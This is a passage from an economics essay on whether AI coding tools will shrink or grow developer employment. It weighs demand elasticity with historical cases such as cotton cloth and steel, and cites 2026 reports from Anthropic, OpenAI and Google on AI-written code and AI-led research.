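If the elasticity were 0.7, developers would have prospered for two decades despite their better tools. Because the tools improved slowly, they would have eliminated fewer jobs than other demand created, and nobody would have noticed the loss. It would become visible only if tools improved quickly.

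With productivity growth of 6 per cent, Bessen's figure since 2022, the two explanations' predictions differ by 1.6 percentage points a year, which is too little to detect in three years of noisy data. Coding jobs have grown by only about 1 per cent a year since ChatGPT's release, less than either explanation predicts, but both explanations include demand from other causes, which the end of the pandemic boom would have reduced.

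A difference-in-differences estimate would need a similar market in which software didn't get cheaper. AI tools have spread through nearly every market at once, so researchers will struggle to find one.

### How demand for cloth stopped responding

Elasticity can also change, as it did for cotton cloth. Productivity in American cotton mills rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but people consumed a hundred times as much cloth, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour. By the middle of the twentieth century, Bessen writes, "closets were full", and lower prices no longer led people to buy much more. Productivity kept rising, and the number of production workers weaving cotton and synthetic cloth fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Imports caused some of the loss, especially after the mid-1990s.

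Bessen's explanation is that people buy a product for its most valuable uses first. When cloth is expensive, a family buys one set of clothes each. As it gets cheaper they buy a second set, and later curtains, until they have few uses left that are worth even a low price. He found the same pattern in steel and cars, though he describes the estimates as very rough:

| Product | Elasticity early on | Elasticity later |
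|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

If productivity had doubled while these elasticities stayed the same, the cotton industry of 1810 would have needed more than twice as many workers, and the industry of 1995 about half as many.

O'Reilly thinks demand for programming is still far from satisfied. The 2026 essay *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* makes the same argument, pointing out that a modern car runs on about 100 million lines of code and that people now use AI to make small tools that were never worth paying anyone to write.

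They may well be right about the present, but the cloth industry is a poor guide to how long this will last. Mill productivity rose by about 3 per cent a year. A thirtyfold increase takes 115 years at that rate, but only 13 years at 30 per cent a year. The faster prices fall, the sooner an industry meets its unmet demand, so software could move from where the cotton industry was in 1810 to where cotton was in 1995 within one developer's career.

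New products could postpone this. Bessen (2019) notes that people who predicted mass unemployment from technology have always failed to foresee major new uses for it. Even so, he limited his argument to the next ten or twenty years, because after that markets might become saturated and AI might replace people completely in many more occupations. In the 2026 report he says developers would lose jobs under the same two conditions, if buyers no longer want new or better software or if nobody has to work to produce it.

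The mills also show that pay can stagnate while an industry booms. O'Reilly, drawing on Bessen's research in Lowell, Massachusetts, writes that wages there stayed flat or depressed for most of the first 50 years of industrialisation. A weaver could have worked an entire career in that time without a lasting raise. Owners kept much of the gain, and workers and inventors took decades to learn how to get the most from the machines.

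### The case that the pattern will continue

People who expect more developers argue that each earlier tool took over the lowest level of the work, and that people moved up to decisions the tool couldn't make. They can hold this view even if they expect AI to become good at writing code. In O'Reilly's history, early programmers entered instructions by flipping switches. Later ones wrote separate code to control each make of printer, until Windows included that code. WordPress then let people with no programming skill build websites, but successful sites became so complex that they needed more specialists than before.

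Gorelik finds today's division of labour between programmers and AI in the Programmer's Apprentice, a research project that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1970s. The program was supposed to handle mundane details while a person made the higher-level connections and checked its work. Gorelik works with an AI assistant in almost exactly this way. He expects the work to keep moving towards the people who decide how a system is structured, and notes that the American classification of occupations added a code for database architects in 2018.

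*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* develops this argument furthest. It divides software work into deciding what to build, carrying out the decision, and delivering a result that somebody can answer for, and argues that AI mainly shortens the second. Studies done before coding agents existed found that developers spent between 9 and 61 per cent of their time writing code. If AI did all of that instantly and the rest of the job took as long as before, a developer at the bottom of this range would produce 10 per cent more, and one at the top about 2.6 times as much.

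The essay also cites a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. AI agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code but only a 30 per cent increase in releases of finished software. Each release may contain more than before, so the count could understate the gain. Still, a gap that wide suggests something other than writing code now limits most projects.

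AI will presumably get better at deciding and checking too. According to the essay, companies will then compete on harder decisions. Once every bank can let AI design a good payment screen, having one gives no bank an advantage, so each will want people to work on whatever AI still does badly. Laws and professional norms can also require a person to take responsibility for software, however capable the AI is.

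O'Reilly adds that customers' standards rise. A single frame of a recent Marvel film may take as long to render as all of the first Pixar film did, because studios used faster computers to make better images.

This is a good reason to expect that people will always have harder decisions to make, but a weaker reason to expect that companies will pay more than two million people to make them. A bank might need 200 developers to build its systems but only 20 of them to decide what the systems should do. The other 180 would stay in work only if the bank wanted ten times as many systems or other employers hired them.

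### The case that the pattern will break

One argument that AI will break the earlier pattern is that it can do more kinds of development work than previous tools. A compiler translated code, but it couldn't propose a design, write tests or review a colleague's changes, and AI systems can do some of each. Gorelik most values a command in his AI tool that makes him state his assumptions and explain why he wants something before it starts to build. He treats this as specification, the part of the job that stays with people, but the tool is already helping him with it.

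Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 30 spent deciding what to build, 40 writing the code and 30 checking it. A tool that did all the writing would leave 60 hours of work. A tool that also halved the deciding and checking would leave 30. At an elasticity of 0.7, total demand for developers' labour would fall by 14 per cent with the first tool and 30 per cent with the second. At an elasticity of 1.5, it would rise by 29 and 83 per cent. So a tool that speeds up more of the work doesn't necessarily mean fewer jobs. But it would cut the price of software much further, and so bring it closer to the point where further price cuts stop raising demand.

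How quickly AI improves may be a bigger problem for individual developers. *The Next Two Years of Software Engineering* (2026) compares today's narrow specialists with the COBOL and Flash developers who failed to move on, and names the pace of change as the main difference. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the length of tasks AI can reliably complete alone has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier.

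Doubling every four months means an eightfold increase in a year. At that rate, if AI can handle programming tasks that take a person an hour, and a developer spends a year learning to do tasks that take a working day, AI will be able to handle those too by the time she finishes. Flash developers didn't face this problem, because no program was getting better at writing JavaScript while they learned it. The example is pessimistic, since some long tasks suit AI much better than others, and a developer could choose a skill that AI is slow to acquire, though she would have to guess correctly which one.

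A developer might also find it harder to leave the field. Developers who lost work in earlier episodes could often take their skills to employers or fields that weren't affected, but AI affects many kinds of office work at once. Bessen considers mass unemployment among developers unlikely in the near future, but he warns that occupations with less elastic demand could lose many jobs. A developer who had planned to fall back on accountancy or technical writing could find those fields shrinking.

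Another objection is that people will want far more software, but developers may not be the ones who make it. *Jevons Inversion* argues that the extra work goes to millions of people who "couldn't write a function by hand" but can direct AI agents. Because they make these programs for their own use, the programs don't need the documentation, security and efficiency that customers expect of a commercial product.

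*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* argues against this. It says the judgement needed to make good decisions and answer for them, rather than the syntax, stopped earlier languages from turning everybody into a programmer. It cites a study in which code accepted from AI agents with little supervision introduced security weaknesses at nine times the rate of code written by people alone. The developers had volunteered to let researchers log their work, so their habits may not be typical.

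Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers some support to each side. It analyses about 400,000 sessions in which people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Users from every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks, which fits the prediction that much of the work will go to people outside software. But the more a user knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction, so expertise still mattered. That expertise may not be a developer's, since the person who knows most about a payroll program's subject may be the payroll manager.

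### What AI coding tools can do in late 2026

Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The article also reports that in the third quarter, the average engineer at Anthropic contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic disclosed the figures for its code as it prepared to sell shares to the public, which LeMagIT also reported in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026).

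A 45-fold increase in code is not a 45-fold increase in productivity. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. The difference matters a great deal in the employment formula:

| | Labour needed at an elasticity of 0.7 | Labour needed at an elasticity of 1.5 |
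|---|---|---|
| Productivity doubles | 19% less | 41% more |
| Productivity rises 45-fold | 68% less | nearly seven times as much |

Research also involves waiting for experiments, so ordinary software work may have sped up by more or less than Anthropic's research. But a forecast that measures productivity in lines of code will exaggerate AI's effect on jobs, whether it predicts more jobs or fewer.

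Who makes the decisions matters more to the dispute than who writes the code. In the sessions Anthropic analysed, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. This fits the case for continuity well, but other results from the company fit it less well. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that, by the company's own measure, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development.

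Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement at difficult points in real research sessions by comparing its choice of the next step with the researcher's. The Next Web reports that the two matched 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Choosing the next step is a smaller decision than choosing a product, and difficult moments aren't a fair sample of a working day. But it is still a decision, and the 13-point gain took five months, much less time than most people would need to retrain.

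OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a similar division of labour. The company says it now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

The agents' abilities remain uneven. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without help, and succeed at 79 per cent of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. But they fail at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference, the part of the system that runs a finished model. A developer who works on inference code is therefore safer for now than one who monitors training runs, even though monitoring might sound more like the supervisory work that will be left to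 humans.

Google's evidence is the most favourable to continuity with the past. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, though AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved. Decrypt reported that month that about 88 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, still needed a human to steer or contribute.

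That percentage counts changes, not hours. Suppose a team used to make 100 changes a day, each taking a developer three hours, for a total of 300 hours. If AI now makes 12 of them alone and a developer spends ten minutes on each of the other 88, the same output takes less than 15 hours. People would still be involved in 88 per cent of the changes, but the team would need 95 per cent fewer developer hours. The figure is therefore good evidence that AI can't yet work unsupervised, but we can't infer much from it about how many supervisors a company needs.

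Google's position may also be changing. In late November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent progress. The help he described may have sped up parts of the work without speeding up the whole by much.

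These companies differ from most employers because they use the newest models before anyone else, employ unusually skilled people, and all sell AI. A hospital's computing department, with old systems and strict rules about patients' records, will probably take longer to reach the same point. But the companies' results suggest which tasks other developers will be doing in a few years.

Checking code is one of those tasks for now. A team at Google Cloud found that once AI agents had made writing software fast, reviewing and integrating the code became the bottleneck. One set of changes was too large for any single reviewer to grasp, and when the team tried to divide it, each part had to wait for another. Companies in this position will pay well for people who can review code quickly and reliably. But they also have more to gain from automating review than from improving code writing further,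 so a developer who moves from writing code to checking it may be moving to the task that AI companies will try to automate next.
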